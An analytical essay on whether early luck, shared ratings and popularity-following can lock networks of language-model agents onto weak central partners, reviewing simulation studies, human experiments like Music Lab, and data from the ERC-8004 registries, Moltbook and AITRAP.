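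Luck does lasting harm only when results are noisy. If each option always gives the same result, and each agent makes two attempts and keeps the better one, the first agent tries both options and everyone then knows which is best.

The argument also depends on agents having similar needs. Both papers cite research in which greedy choice works well because the tasks vary. An agent with a legal question and one with a programming problem may rationally choose different partners, so the record comes to cover more partners without anyone exploring on purpose. A market where thousands of agents perform nearly identical tasks lacks this protection.

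### Whether more communication spreads early errors

If shared results can mislead a whole group, limiting who sees them might help. The philosopher Kevin Zollman made this argument in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). He simulated scientists choosing between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist used the method that seemed better so far and updated that judgement using their own results and those of their network neighbours.

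Groups in which every scientist saw everyone's results reached agreement faster than groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two others' results. But the fully connected groups agreed on the worse method more often. A misleading run of results spreads slowly in a ring, so other scientists keep testing the better method long enough to discover its value.

Splitting the hundred agents choosing between A and B into ten groups, each with its own ratings, gives a simple example of the trade-off. If each group has a 6 per cent risk of settling on A, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one group will, but practically no chance that all ten will. If the groups later compare their records, one group that still uses B is enough to correct the others.

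Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor questioned how general Zollman's result was and ran his model across a much wider range of conditions (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard to learn, meaning that the groups were small, each scientist produced little data per round and the two methods were almost equally good. In other conditions, fully connected groups were about as reliable and learned faster.

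Their reply weakens the case for restricting communication in a large market, where agents that keep testing both partners soon learn from thousands of tasks which one is better. But even a large market has little data about a new agent, whose first few ratings fall in the narrow range where Zollman's effect appears.

The two models also differ in how long testing continues. Zollman's scientists start with different beliefs, so some keep using a method after a run of bad results has led others to stop. The unbiased customers in *Bandit Social Learning* have the same information and respond to it in the same way, so they all stop at once. So the safety of shared ratings depends partly on how differently their readers interpret them.

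### What people did when they could see others' choices

In an experiment known as Music Lab, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran several copies of one market with real people, which they described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

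Popularity was more unequal in the worlds with visible counts, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. Inequality and unpredictability increased when Salganik and colleagues listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across the page. Even so, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

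This is strong evidence for path dependence, because the worlds were reruns with the same songs and similar people. It is weaker evidence for lock-in, because about 700 people passed through each world and nobody knows whether "Lockdown" would have stayed on top after 70,000.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested how long a false lead lasts. Partway through the experiment, they reversed the displayed popularity of the songs, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false ranking became partly true because people downloaded what seemed popular. But the very best songs climbed back over time. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, which means that many of them did not simply accept the displayed counts.

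Arnout van de Rijt argued in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) that such recoveries are normal. He reanalysed earlier experiments in which inferior options started out much more popular, and found that the better options gained ground in every one. In his view, an inferior option's lead usually shrinks unless people give popularity much more weight than quality.

A result in Pemantle's survey helps to reconcile these findings. Let x be the weaker option's current share, and let g(x) be the chance that the next person picks it. If g changes smoothly with x, the share can settle only at a value where g(x) = x. Wherever g(x) is lower than x, the weaker option's share tends to fall.

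Suppose that 30 per cent of people would choose the weaker option if they judged for themselves. If a fraction s of people instead copy a randomly chosen predecessor, then

g(x) = sx + 0.3(1 − s).

This equals x only when x is 0.3, so a false lead always disappears eventually, even if nine people in ten copy. With that much copying, the correction is very slow, because the total number of choices must grow about a thousandfold to halve the error.

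The result changes if the same fraction s instead picks whichever option is ahead. Once the weaker option leads, its share moves towards s + 0.3(1 − s). If s is more than about 29 per cent, that value is over one half, and the weaker option can stay ahead. If s is 90 per cent, it can keep 93 per cent of the choices permanently. Following the leader can therefore prevent the correction that copying individuals only delays. A page that ranks options by popularity encourages people to follow the leader, which may be why the ranked version of Music Lab was less predictable.

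People in these experiments could also listen to a song before downloading it, so even those who arrived late could easily judge an unpopular song for themselves. An agent usually has to give a partner real work to find out how good that partner is, and an agent that trusts the ratings may never do so.

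## Who becomes central in experimental networks of language-model agents

In several experiments, language-model agents have built networks in which a few agents became far more central than the rest. This concentration may have nothing to do with luck. Whether luck explains it depends on what the agents knew about one another when they chose their connections, whether some were more capable than others, and whether the same agents became central when researchers repeated the experiment.

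### A network grown in a hundred steps

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) grew networks from two types of agent, which differed in their language model, their assigned role or both. Each network began with four unconnected agents, two of each type, and grew for 100 steps. A new agent joined in about half of the steps, so a finished network had about 54 agents. Each new agent was equally likely to be of either type. In the other steps, existing agents made further contacts with one another.

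Each step consisted of three attempted contacts. For each one, a control program picked a sender and a receiver, and the sender wrote a paragraph to persuade the receiver to work with it. If the receiver accepted, it decided how much text to take from the sender, how many extra rounds of discussion to allow and how much reasoning effort to spend. These three amounts together set the weight of a link from the sender to the receiver.

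Each agent held only part of the evidence, so it had a reason to seek partners. In the question-answering task, each agent had one of five passages from a story. In the debate task, each had one of five short statements on a topic, such as whether language apps can make someone fluent, and a complete answer had to combine all five.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured a type's influence by dividing the communication its members sent by the communication they received. If one type sends 60 per cent of all communication and receives 50 per cent, its influence is 1.2 and the other type's is 0.8. An agent is therefore influential if others listen to it more than it listens to them. A broker is different because it has to receive messages to pass them on.

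### Strong models and favoured roles

When the types differed only in their model, the stronger model usually had more influence. GPT-4.1 had more influence than GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash more than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3-70B more than Llama 3.1-8B. Commercial models from OpenAI, Google and xAI also tended to have more influence than open models from other developers, though two of those open models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters.

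Assigned roles could outweigh the model. Zhang and Krishnamurthy tested three pairs of roles.

| Task | Role with more influence | Role with less influence |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Explainer | Verifier |
| Question answering | Comprehensive Analyst | Selective Analyst |
| Debate | Proponent | Opponent |

The same roles were generally the most influential whether all the agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash or all ran on a GPT model. Zhang and Krishnamurthy then gave the less influential roles Gemini 3.5 Flash and the more influential ones the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The agents on the weaker model still usually had more influence. They call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the invisible barriers that keep some groups out of top positions.

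The receivers' instructions may explain this result. A receiver saw the sender's role, model name, evidence and pitch, but no record of its past answers. It had instructions to favour the agent it judged more reliable, based on how persuasive, representative and confident the pitch was. Receivers may have preferred Explainers because of their title, or because an agent told to explain writes a better pitch than one told to check. Stronger models may also have benefited from better pitches or familiar names. Hiding the titles and model names from receivers would help separate these explanations.

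It is also unclear how weak these central agents were as partners. Zhang and Krishnamurthy rank models by size and version, but a large model instructed to be a Selective Analyst may have less to offer than a small one instructed to be comprehensive. Only a test of the group's answers can show whether the weaker models were also the worse partners.

### How central agents affected the group's answers

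Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze the finished networks and let the agents exchange information for five rounds on each of 50 questions. When the influential agents were also the more reliable ones, the share of agents with a correct answer rose from round to round and the share repeating false claims fell. When the influential agents were less reliable, both trends reversed. False claims spread faster and further if they came from central agents, while those from agents at the edge often didn't spread. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the harm came from central agents that were unreliable on the task, not from a weaker model.

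The researchers also tried reducing the favoured type's advantage by subtracting a fixed amount, β, from the weight of every link from that type to the other, such as from an Explainer to a Verifier. A larger β modestly improved the group's answers overall when the favoured type was less reliable, but gradually worsened them when it was more reliable. The debate task showed the same pattern.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy conclude that designers should strengthen the advantage of reliable agents and weaken that of unreliable ones. The experiment only weakened an advantage, so it supports the second half of this advice better than the first. The method also requires knowing which type is less reliable, since weakening the wrong type's advantage does harm.

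### Why these weak hubs are not a matter of luck

Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that each type's share of communication settles at a fixed value, but they assume that only one such value exists and that the network approaches it from any starting point. These assumptions rule out path dependence between types, so the theorem is not evidence against it.

The experiment also has some preferential attachment built in. The control program picks a receiver of a given type with probability

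(D₁ + 1.5 N₁) / (D + 1.5 N),

where D₁ is the communication that type has received so far, N₁ is its number of agents, and D and N are the totals for both types. By step 100, D is 300 and N is about 54, so past communication makes up nearly four fifths of the total weight. A similar rule applies to senders. A type that is already prominent therefore gets more chances to form links, whatever the other agents think of it. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that the outcome reflects both this rule and the agents' own decisions.

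The rule is too weak to lock in a lucky lead, however. Suppose the agents treat both types alike, but by chance one type has received a share x of all communication. Because newcomers are equally likely to be of either type, the expected share of that type in the next step is about

0.6x + 0.2.

This equals x only when x is one half, so the lead tends to disappear, like the false lead among people who copy a random predecessor. It disappears slowly, and a type that happened to have 70 per cent by step 10 would still average about 58 per cent by step 100. A single run might therefore show a gap due to luck, but such gaps would favour Verifiers as often as Explainers.

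The measured differences were much more regular than that. For two pairs of models, Zhang and Krishnamurthy used the average preferences between types to predict each type's share of communication over the 100 steps. Their predictions were off by 10 to 11 per cent on average.

Luck plays a larger part in which Explainer becomes central, but early success hardly helps an Explainer get there. Once the program has chosen a type, it picks among the individuals of that type with equal probability, and the receiver does not see how many links the sender has. A well-connected Explainer is therefore no more likely to gain the next link than any other Explainer.

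Some agents still ended up with many more links than others, partly because they had joined earlier. With these settings, each of the four original agents takes part in about 24 attempted contacts on average, while an agent that joins halfway through takes part in about 9. A network can therefore have a few highly connected agents even if none of them prefer popular partners.

The weak hubs in this experiment thus result from a systematic bias. In a rerun, Explainers would again be the most central agents, though perhaps a different Explainer would rank first.

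### The same fifty agents, ten times

A rerun test needs agents that keep the same identity in every run. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated world of 50 such agents ten times in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. Each agent had a fixed persona (a written description of the person it was to play) and a memory that it wrote itself. The agents had no task and no list of partners to choose from. They could post publicly, send private messages or join group discussions.

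All ten worlds started with the same personas and empty memories, and all the agents ran on the model Qwen3.5-122B. The worlds differed only because of randomness in the model's answers and its effect on the timing of the agents' turns, so the conditions were close to ideal for detecting path dependence.

In every world, the agents first contacted many others and then concentrated on a few. Alisch and colleagues call a pair sustained if the two were in contact for at least seven hours in a row, even if one was only reading the other's posts. Within 56 hours, an average world had about 81 sustained pairs out of a possible 1,225. The average agent had 3.2 sustained partners and devoted 58 per cent of its sustained contact to one of them. The networks looked more like the pairs in Skyrms and Pemantle's model of agents that forget than like a star.

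Alisch and colleagues counted how many pairs recurred and compared the count with two random baselines. In the first, all pairs are equally likely. In the second, each agent keeps the same number of partners in each world, but the partners are shuffled.

| Worlds in which a pair was sustained | Pairs observed | Expected with each agent's number of partners kept | Expected if all pairs were equally likely |
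|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 544 | 549.1 | 604.8 |
| 2 or more | 174 | 188.8 | 167.9 |
| 3 or more | 56 | 53.3 | 29.5 |
| 4 or more | 23 | 12.2 | 3.5 |
| 5 or more | 6 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

Alisch and colleagues emphasise the 23 pairs that recurred in at least four worlds, nearly twice as many as expected from how many partners each agent had. But their full counts imply that two worlds shared only about nine sustained pairs on average, so nearly nine in ten of the pairs in one world were missing from another. Which pairs formed lasting relationships depended mostly on how each run unfolded.

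### Whether the same agents became central

Alisch and colleagues did not report which agents had the most partners in each world, but the table contains indirect evidence that some agents tended to have many partners in world after world. The expected number of pairs recurring in four or more worlds is 12.2 in one of the last two columns and 3.5 in the other. The two columns would be about the same if each agent's number of partners were set by chance anew in each world.

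The size of the difference suggests that agents' typical numbers of partners had a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 around the average of 3.2. A sociable agent might have five partners in a typical world, and a reserved one might have two. It is unknown how far luck moved an agent above or below its usual number in a single world, so the counts cannot show how often the most connected agent changed.

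The personas are a likely source of these stable differences. They were the same in all ten worlds and strongly affected how agents expressed themselves, including how extroverted they sounded. If an agent is central because its persona makes it talkative, its type explains its position.

Early events seem to have mattered more for the choice of partners. The longer two agents had been in contact, the more likely they were to continue, with the probability reaching about 90 per cent per hour after seven hours. Once a pair fell silent, its chance of resuming contact in any hour was 1.4 per cent. A weak start could therefore end a relationship permanently, much as one bad result can end a greedy agent's dealings with a good partner.

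Pairs of agents that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours were 1.24 times as likely as average to become sustained in any later hour of contact. Similar personalities made little difference. The amount the two agents wrote to each other at the start was a better predictor, and adding their emotional expression barely improved the forecast. Since the worlds began identically, part of this early activity must have been due to chance. But these are correlations, and two agents may also write a lot early on because their personas suit each other.

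In a more direct test, Alisch and colleagues swapped the memories and past conversations of two agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, left their personas unchanged, and restarted the world. With Leonard's history, Jacquelynn sent 1,148 messages in 24 hours, compared with 53 when the researchers restarted the same world without a swap. After the swap, she addressed 37 per cent of her messages to Leonard's former regular partners. One of these partners stopped writing to Leonard and began writing to Jacquelynn.

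An agent's position therefore depends partly on its accumulated history, which differs from run to run even when the persona stays the same. The effect was weaker on average across four agents that received another agent's history. Their choice of partners moved about a third of the way towards the other agent's.

None of this is lock-in, because without tasks no agent is a better partner than another. The findings also depend on the model. In ten worlds run on Llama 4 Scout, no pair recurred in four or more worlds, although the agents again concentrated on a few partners. The average agent kept up contact with 39 of the 49 others in a single world run on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and with 23 in a single world run on GLM-4.5-Air, far too many in both cases for any one partner to dominate.

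The network's overall shape was much more stable than its individual links. Of 37 measures, such as how densely connected the agents were, 32 counted as stable across the ten worlds, although the researchers' criterion allowed a standard deviation of up to 71 per cent of the average. Someone who has observed one world can therefore predict roughly how concentrated the next will be, but can predict much less well which agents will be linked.

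### Choosing by popularity alone

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, removed personality and history. In their basic experiment, a language model played a new member joining a social network. It saw the meaningless names and connection counts of up to 50 randomly selected members and had to choose a few to connect with. The researchers repeated this until the network had 1,500 members, using small models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

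The models' choices came closer to always selecting the most connected members on the list than to selecting members in proportion to their popularity. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that the models may simply have relied on the only information they had.

A strict version of this rule makes the first choice decisive. Suppose the network starts with four members, all linked to one another, and each newcomer picks the three most connected members it sees. The first newcomer has to choose three from a four-way tie. Those three now have four links each, while the fourth original member still has three. As long as later newcomers can see everyone, they will all choose the same three. When the network reaches 50 members, each of the three has 49 links and the fourth original member still has 3.

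After that, newcomers see only some of the members, so the leaders miss out on many links. But they gain a link whenever they appear on the list. By the time there are 350 members, each leader can expect to have nearly 150 links, although only one arbitrary choice set the leaders apart from an identical founder.

That choice may not be random, since a bias towards certain names or list positions could make the same member win every time. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran each experiment 30 times but averaged the results, which shows the shape of the networks but not which members became hubs. Even if luck decided, no better member was passed over, because the members had no quality to compare.

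When the list included a social characteristic, it influenced the models' choices alongside popularity. For example, the models strongly preferred members who shared their assigned political views. Members described as male also linked to female members more often than the reverse, and members without a college degree linked to graduates more often than the reverse. The favoured groups ended up with significantly more links, which is again a systematic bias.

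Papachristou and Yuan (2025), in *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, found a similar mixture of preferences. They compared language models' choices with human ones in friendship, telephone and employment networks. The models favoured members who were popular, shared contacts with them or were similar to them, although in workplaces they tended to choose people unlike themselves. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), similarity had the strongest influence on choices in real-world networks.

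Papachristou and Yuan's models picked from lists of candidates with labelled characteristics, which Alisch and colleagues think explains why similarity mattered so much. Their own agents, which had to learn about one another through conversation, showed hardly any preference for similar personalities. A directory of agents resembles the labelled list, so it may encourage agents to choose by type even where free interaction would not. But Papachristou and Yuan measured how a typical choice is made, so their results can't show whether separate runs would produce the same central member.

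### Identical agents working on a task

Luck can have the most influence when agents are identical and build on one another's work. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) studied groups of 8 to 512 agents with the same model, prompt and tools. The agents worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. Each agent saw the task, its neighbours and a history of earlier steps. It could revise, dispute or combine other agents' claims, or delegate parts of the work.

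The researchers fixed the pattern of communication in advance, so the agents chose which claims to work on but did not choose their links. Some groups were arranged in a chain, and others in a star, where the middle agent was central by design. In other groups every agent could reach every other, and in one arrangement a reputation system selected the peers an agent consulted.

Venkatesh and Cui found that claims with more past activity attracted more new activity. They model the chance that an agent picks a claim as proportional to

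x^β,

where x is the number of times agents have already acted on the claim. In their account, agents whose claims attract attention early remain central, and an elite emerges from equals. In groups of 512, the most active tenth of the agents contributed 29 per cent of the work.

If this account is right, the elite owes its position to early luck, but the measured attraction was weak. For GPT-4o-mini, the main model, β was about 0.16, so a claim with ten times the activity was only 1.4 times as likely to be picked. In the growing networks that Dereich and Mörters studied, no leader stays ahead permanently when the exponent is one half or less. An early lead could still have lasted until the end of the experimental runs, which were only 20 steps long.

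Venkatesh and Cui compare the top tenth's share of contributions with the 10 per cent it would have if every agent contributed equally. This also makes the elite look more remarkable than it may be, because even random distribution produces inequality. If agents made two contributions each on average, distributed at random, the most active tenth would make about 24 per cent of them. With more contributions per agent, the share would be lower. A fair test of reinforcement would have to compare the observed share with the share expected if the same number of contributions were distributed at random among the same number of agents.

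Venkatesh and Cui ran every configuration five times with different random seeds. Inequality hardly changed between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points in the top tenth's share. They did not check whether the same agents made up the elite each time. If its members changed from run to run, that would confirm path dependence, but it would not show lock-in on a weak agent, because all the agents were equally capable.

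### Starting with a random centre

A more direct test for luck is to make a randomly chosen agent the centre and see whether it stays there. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) describes such a design. In one condition, a randomly selected agent starts as the centre of a group of all 30 agents. In the other, all 30 start independently and may volunteer to become a centre. Both conditions then follow the same rules for 20 rounds, in which centres can step down, members can leave and free agents can volunteer.

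Each simulation is paired with one of the other kind that uses the same random draws, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the starting point. But with only five pairs, all five would lean the same way one time in 16 even if the starting point made no difference and each pair were equally likely to lean either way.

The same design could test whether a weak agent can remain the central broker, if the agents differed in ability. Researchers would start some runs with the weakest agent at the centre and others with the strongest, and members would learn an agent's quality only by working with it. If the strongest agent stayed central when it started there, and the weakest did too, long after the members had had time to find a better one, the starting position would have decided the outcome.

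## What deployed agent systems show

Researchers can't restart a live system or choose which agent begins at the centre, as they can in an experiment, and the system's operators may change the rules while it runs. Three live systems have still produced enough public data to look for signs of lock-in: the ERC-8004 registries, where agents receive ratings; Moltbook, a social network for agents; and AITRAP, a small economy in which agents build on one another's reasoning.

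### Ratings on public blockchains

ERC-8004 stores identity and reputation in separate registries. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file that describes it and lists its services. The reputation registry stores feedback, which consists of a number and up to two labels for what the number measures, such as uptime. Anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can leave feedback, without proving that they have dealt with the agent. The registry does not calculate an official score, so anyone using the feedback has to decide which records to average.

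The design also includes a third registry, for independent checks of agents' work. It would be the natural source of evidence about the quality of that work, but it was not yet running on any of the three blockchains Xiong and colleagues examined.

A study of every entry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch of the registries in early 2026 until 13 May found 173,473 registered agents. Few had a valid file that listed at least one service: 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base. That is about 12,000 agents in all, and their listed services may not work.

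The earliest records are especially sparse. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that developers registered the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum within 7.7 hours, and that ten owners held just over half of them. About ten weeks later, these agents had 980 feedback records. A single account left 66 per cent of those records, so the agents' scores hardly reflected the experience of many clients.

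Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers by tracing where each reviewer's account got its first money. They flagged reviewers whose accounts shared a source as probably coordinated, then recalculated every agent's score without those reviewers.

| Blockchain | Reviewers | Share of reviewers flagged | Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | Rated agents left with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
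| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

Altogether, about 82 per cent of the rated agents would have no feedback left. Strangers may buy their first coins from the same exchange, so a shared source of money doesn't prove coordination. But the largest groups also left the same scores and labels on one agent after another, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing.

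### Luck and fake ratings

Honest luck could make a weak agent a hub here only if clients tried several agents, happened to get good results from the weak one and published them, and later clients followed those ratings. The registries document almost none of this. Only about 900 of the 155,300 feedback records came with proof of payment or a link to a task, so it is impossible to tell which of the others describe real dealings.

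The scores also don't measure quality in any consistent way. Some are out of 5, some are out of 100, and others are revenue in dollars. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether the scores influenced anyone's choice of agent. There was also little trade to influence, since the median agent on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received $0.70.

They also compared the scores of agents that are on more than one blockchain and found no significant correlation between blockchains. But the blockchains have different reviewers who use different scales, so an agent's scores would disagree even if luck played no part. The comparison is therefore not a rerun like the Music Lab worlds, which similar people visited.

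A weak agent can also rise through fake ratings. Xiong and colleagues estimate that pushing a typical agent's score past a high threshold costs less than six US cents. If customers share ratings and choose greedily, an invented early success could lead them all to choose a weak agent permanently, just as a lucky early success can.

This lock-in would not be due to chance, because the operator most willing to cheat would have the advantage in every rerun. It is also harder to prevent, since a few more honest trials usually correct bad luck, while an operator who invents ratings can keep adding more.

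Fake ratings can also push an agent down. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged reviewers raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The scores mix different scales, so the sizes of these changes mean little, but the drop shows that an agent's reputation can suffer through no fault or bad luck of its own.

### Attention on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026. Agents write posts, comment and vote, while people mostly watch. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, explain that an agent joins by installing instructions. Following them, the agent fetches a checklist from the site every thirty minutes and carries it out.

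A comment is a weaker tie than a link in a trust network, because the commenting agent hires no one and takes little risk. But if agents tend to gather around early favourites, that pattern should appear in the comments on a site with tens of thousands of agents.

Several studies of Moltbook found that a small minority of agents received a disproportionate share of the attention. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covered the platform's first three and a half days and found a hub-and-spoke pattern, in which the busiest agents mostly interacted with much less active ones. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) used a snapshot from 2 February and found that a tenth of the agents received nearly half of all interactions. Votes were even more unequal. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found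 that 1 per cent of accounts received 97 per cent of the upvotes in the first twelve days.

Yet Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied the same twelve days and found no lasting authorities. They built a separate network for each day and ranked the agents by PageRank, which gives more weight to attention from agents that receive a lot of attention themselves. The top ten agents' share of total PageRank fell sharply after the first few days and stayed low, and the leaders changed from day to day.

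Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking the agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 of these requests received any comments, and only one received recommendations of users or posts that existed. Those recommendations were inconsistent with one another.

### Why the Moltbook studies disagree

Part of the difference comes from adding up attention over time, which can make totals very unequal even if no agent keeps its position. Suppose a different agent receives half of all comments on each of ten equally busy days. Over the whole period, those ten agents out of thousands have received at least half of the comments, although none led for more than a day.

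The size of the leading group matters too. The top tenth in Hou and Ji's snapshot was about 1,700 agents, far too many to form a star. In Li and colleagues' totals for the twelve days, the agent with the most comments received about 0.25 per cent of all comments, and the top ten together received less than 2 per cent.

Growth also made early leaders look more dominant than they were. Li and colleagues' network had 19 agents on the first day, so the top ten made up more than half of it. A week later it had more than 23,000, and the top ten's share would have fallen even if agents had not changed how they chose whom to answer.

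Li and colleagues' method for identifying leaders may exaggerate how often the leaders changed. It ranks the agents, finds the largest gap between adjacent agents and counts everyone above that gap as a leader. There is always a largest gap, so the method produces at least one leader every day, even when the top agents are almost level. Some of the changes may therefore just be nearly equal agents swapping places.

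An agent can make itself central by commenting on many others, without any of them choosing it, so it also matters whether a study counts the comments agents write or the ones they receive. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) found a densely connected core of 0.9 per cent of the agents. The network was most vulnerable to the removal of agents that had commented on many others. One account had written more than 120,000 comments.

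Price and colleagues ranked agents twice, once as commenters and once as authors who attract comments. No agent was in the top twenty of both lists.

Votes are the least reliable measure. Price and colleagues recorded a post with 886,840 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues' data covered the same days plus another month, but their highest count for any post was 7,858. The site may have deleted the post or corrected its count between the two collections. Either way, the most extreme inequality may depend on votes that the site later removed.

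Samples from the same period also differed greatly in size. Price and colleagues had 20,040 posts, while Li and colleagues had 290,251. Price and colleagues warn that their sample may favour early users.

### Early arrivals and lasting positions

The strongest hint of an early advantage comes from Price and colleagues, who divided authors into four equal groups by the date of their first post. Authors in the earliest group had received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 in the latest group. A few very popular posts raised the earliest group's average, but the medians also differed, at 21 and 1.

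Price and colleagues point out that this could have causes other than popularity attracting more popularity. The earliest agents had more days to collect votes and faced less competition. They may also have had more skilled operators, received promotion from the site or written better posts. If the same agents always arrive first, most of these advantages are systematic and not due to luck.

Popularity seems to reinforce itself. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma, a reputation score linked to votes, was the best predictor of whether a post received any response. A post's length and whether it contained links were almost unrelated to its number of upvotes. But karma was a poor record of past dealings. The agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written only four posts, and across all agents karma was almost unrelated to activity.

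Few agents stayed active long enough to hold a position. Of the 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times during the 40 days, 92.7 per cent had stopped doing so at least two days before the end. A hub in a trust network can keep its place only if it and its partners remain active.

Its partners also need some way to remember it. Li and colleagues say Moltbook's agents have their own memory, but Zerhoudi and colleagues say they have none that lasts between sessions. An agent without memory could still follow a visible score, but it could not return to a partner based on its own past experience.

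The site's design explains some of the patterns. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to date six changes to the instructions. Agents ignored general advice to vote for good posts until it became a step in the checklist, and a redesign of the checklist in March halved the daily number of posts. Agents that follow the same checklist will behave alike in every rerun, no matter which ones get lucky early.

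A broker should have high betweenness, a measure of how many of the shortest paths between other agents run through it. Price and colleagues calculated it for a network that links agents who posted in the same community. The top agent scored about twice as high as the second and more than five times as high as the third. *MoltGraph* (2026) found that, over a 30-day window, the top 1 per cent of agents held 46 per cent of all betweenness, compared with 29 per cent of overall engagement, so betweenness was more concentrated than engagement.

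These agents probably passed little on to others. Li and colleagues compared agents' own posts from before and after they commented on a post, and found that they moved no closer to its content than chance would predict. A weak broker in Song and van der Schaar's model keeps its partners because it gives them access to others, but there is little evidence that anyone on Moltbook gained anything from being connected through a central agent.

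Moltbook therefore offers plenty of evidence of concentration but little of lock-in. Votes don't show which agents would have been better to follow, the site has run only once, and the one study that tracked the leaders daily found that they kept changing.

### An economy of 22 agents

AITRAP is closer to a market because its agents earn credits when they build on one another's work. In *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, Lei and Lei (2026) studied its first nine days in October 2026. Its 22 agents, each running a different language model, wrote about 96,000 short steps of reasoning. Each step continues an earlier one, so researchers can trace who built on whose work.

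An agent earns credits for writing a step, and the agent whose step it continues receives a further tenth of that reward, which rewards agents for attracting followers. A tax takes between 25 and 75 per cent of an agent's earnings, depending on how much it has already earned that day. The first agent to continue another agent's step at certain points deep in a chain of reasoning also earns a bonus of 180 credits, which rewards agents for exploring steps that nobody has continued.

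The platform did not award the bonus as announced. Lei and Lei examined 354 steps that met the announced conditions and found that only 36 had received it, because the platform also required another agent to continue the new step. An agent that relied on the announcement would have misjudged which partners were worth building on.

Lei and Lei measured concentration by giving each agent a score that seems to depend largely on how often other agents continue its steps. They also calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have equal scores and 1 when one agent has the entire score.

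| Date | Share of the top four agents | Share of the top ten agents | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October | 97.2% | Not kept | At least 0.79 |
| 22 October | Not reported | 92–93% | 0.582 |
| 24 October | Not reported | 92–93% | 0.579 |
| 25 October | 49.4% | 92–93% | 0.577 |

Lei and Lei did not report a coefficient for 19 October, but it must have been at least 0.79 (0.972 − 4/22), because the top four of the 22 agents held 97.2 per cent of the total. Most of the fall in inequality must therefore have happened by 22 October.

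The platform changed its rules twice during those three days. On the evening of 19 October, it replaced a tax that had taken up to 98 per cent of high earnings with the milder one. Two days later, it raised the rewards for several kinds of step and stopped automatically steering some agents towards extending existing chains. The changes came so close together that Lei and Lei do not attribute the fall to any one of them.

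Lei and Lei suggest that taxes and refunds affect the activity scores, so a new rule could have caused part of the fall in the shares without any agent changing its partners. The number of competitors is also uncertain. If some of the 22 agents belong together, the top four's share on 25 October was 56.7 per cent instead of 49.4.

These figures make it hard to argue that the top four's early lead was permanent. The other 18 agents went from 2.8 per cent of the total to about half in six days. But the gains went mostly to agents in the top ten, and the remaining twelve still had only 7 or 8 per cent between them. Inactivity explains some of this, because six of the 22 agents appeared to have stopped by 25 October. The tax may also have protected established agents because, as Lei and Lei point out, it fell on agents writing new steps and largely spared the owners of old steps that others kept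 continuing.

The most suggestive case is an agent called qwenwork, which had a score of 7,782 after writing only eight steps, while another agent had written 3,533 steps and scored 178. Qwenwork's steps may have been unusually good, or they may have appeared early and attracted followers because other agents had already continued them. Either explanation fits the score, which measures how much activity a step attracted, not whether its reasoning was correct.

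The shares also don't show whether the same four agents led on both dates, so we can't tell from them how long any agent kept its lead. The first author created the platform. The main comparison depends on the readings for 19 and 25 October, which nobody else can check because they come from notes made at the time and not from archived data.

### What a log would have to show

None of the three systems independently measures how good its agents are, so researchers can't say that a better agent lost out. The records of first contacts are more complete. Moltbook's comments go back to its launch, so researchers can reconstruct who answered whom first, but a comment is not a test of whether another agent does good work. ERC-8004's feedback also goes back to the start, but records of the jobs it should be based on do not. AITRAP records who first continued a step, but not whether doing so was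 a good choice.

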